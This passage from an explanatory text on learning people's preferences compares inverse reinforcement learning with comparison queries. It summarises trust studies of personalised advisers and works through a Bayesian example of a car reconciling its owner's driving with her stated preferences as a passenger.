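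Each student worked with three advisers. On a scale from 0 to 1, average trust was 0.65 for the adviser that adopted the student's inferred weights, 0.45 for one that inferred them but kept using its own weights to make recommendations, and 0.42 for one that learned nothing about the student. Students also followed the adaptive adviser more often (36 times out of 40, compared with 28 or 29 for the others) and reported a lower workload with it. They believed they had performed better with it, but their measured performance didn't differ significantly. Bhat and colleagues suggest that the students usually had enough information to decide well without help.

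In simulations, a mismatch between the adviser's values and the person's reduced trust mainly when threats were common. Trust could also fall when both were extremely averse to risk, because the person judged the advice by how each site turned out, and caution often looked unnecessary afterwards. *Evaluating the Impact of Personalized Value Alignment in Human-Robot Interaction* (Bhat and Shi, 2023) reports two experiments on a similar task with 54 people in total. Personalisation improved trust when the adviser started without a good estimate of people's values, but didn't seem to improve trust or performance when it started with one. The two papers may share participants, so they shouldn't count as independent confirmation.

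These results don't show that IRL earns more trust than asking people what they want. Before each mission, Bhat and colleagues had the students set a slider to show how they weighed health against time. An adviser that used this setting directly would have been an excellent comparison with the IRL adviser, and would have taken a few seconds of each student's time.

### The methods side by side

The table brings together the practical differences, including those from the earlier studies of driving and robotics.

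| | IRL from demonstrations | Comparison queries | Demonstrations, then queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human time | Almost none if the person does the task anyway | Time to watch and judge each pair; 70 to 100 queries in two simulated tasks | About 30 minutes to train a robot arm |
| Skill required | Doing the task reasonably well | Telling better from worse on a screen | A rough demonstration, then judgement |
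| Computation | Usually a new plan whenever the weights change | A search for each query, which took 36 to 46 seconds in two tasks, or about 3 per query in batches | Both, with about 45 seconds per query for the robot arm |
| Rare cases | Missing unless they happen or a simulator stages them | The designer or software can show them | The queries can fill gaps in the demonstrations |
| Realism | High on a real road, lower in a simulator | Usually a screen, without real consequences | Real behaviour first, then judgements on a screen |
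| Information per item | Many linked decisions, but little if the person acts almost at random | At most one bit from a two-way choice | A broad start, then small refinements |

Combining demonstrations with questions looks attractive for an ordinary car, because the demonstrations take almost no extra effort and the questions can cover situations that don't come up in a week of driving. The case for combining them is weaker for a robot arm that its owner can barely steer, and weaker still when the demonstrations and the answers conflict.

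### One owner or two?

The owner of the merging car cut in when she was driving (A), but when she watched two rides as a passenger, she preferred staying behind the lorry (C). With β = 5 for both, the car can reach three different conclusions, depending on which records it uses.

| Evidence | Hurried (w = 0.2) | Even-handed (w = 0.5) | Cautious (w = 0.8) | What the car does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
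| Her driving | 0.66 | 0.29 | 0.06 | Cuts in |
| Her answer | 0.06 | 0.33 | 0.61 | Stays behind |
| Both pooled | 0.22 | 0.58 | 0.20 | Waits for a space |

Pooling assumes a single reward function, so it selects the candidate that makes the two choices together most likely. A hurried owner would rarely have picked C, and a cautious one would rarely have cut in, but an even-handed owner could easily have done either by chance.

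More evidence of the same kind makes this worse. If she cuts in five times and picks C each time, the probability of the even-handed candidate rises to about 99%. An even-handed owner would very rarely produce that record, but the other two candidates would produce it even more rarely. The software therefore assigns near certainty to the best explanation on its list without detecting how poorly that explanation fits.

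The car could notice this by also considering a second explanation, in which she has one weight as a driver and another as a passenger. Suppose each weight is equally likely to be 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8, independently of the other. After one merge and one answer, the two-weight explanation predicts her choices about twice as well as the single-weight one. After five of each, it predicts them more than 400 times as well. A car that compared the two explanations would stop pooling her merges and answers long before it became sure that she was even-handed.

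If the two roles were completely separate, nothing the car learned from her driving would help it choose a ride for her. A compromise is to keep one weight w for both roles and bring back the penalty for her unease as a passenger, where c sets how much small gaps bother her.

If c is equally likely to be 0 or 0.6 beforehand, her two choices raise the probability of 0.6 to 72%. The most likely single explanation is then that she is in a hurry and dislikes small gaps when she isn't in control (w = 0.2 and c = 0.6, at 37%). The car would stay behind the lorry, which scores 0.38, slightly more than the 0.37 for waiting for a space. A sensible next query would ask her to compare those two rides.

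This assumes that the conflict arises because she was driving in one case and riding in the other. She may instead describe herself as more patient than she is, in which case a separate passenger weight would only preserve her flattering answer. To help tell which explanation is right, the car could show her the same two merges and ask which she would choose if she were driving. If she picks A, her answer matches how she drove, and the conflict probably comes from the difference between driving and riding. If she picks C, her answer contradicts what she did as a driver, and the car should show her the recording before it relies on either her answer or her driving.
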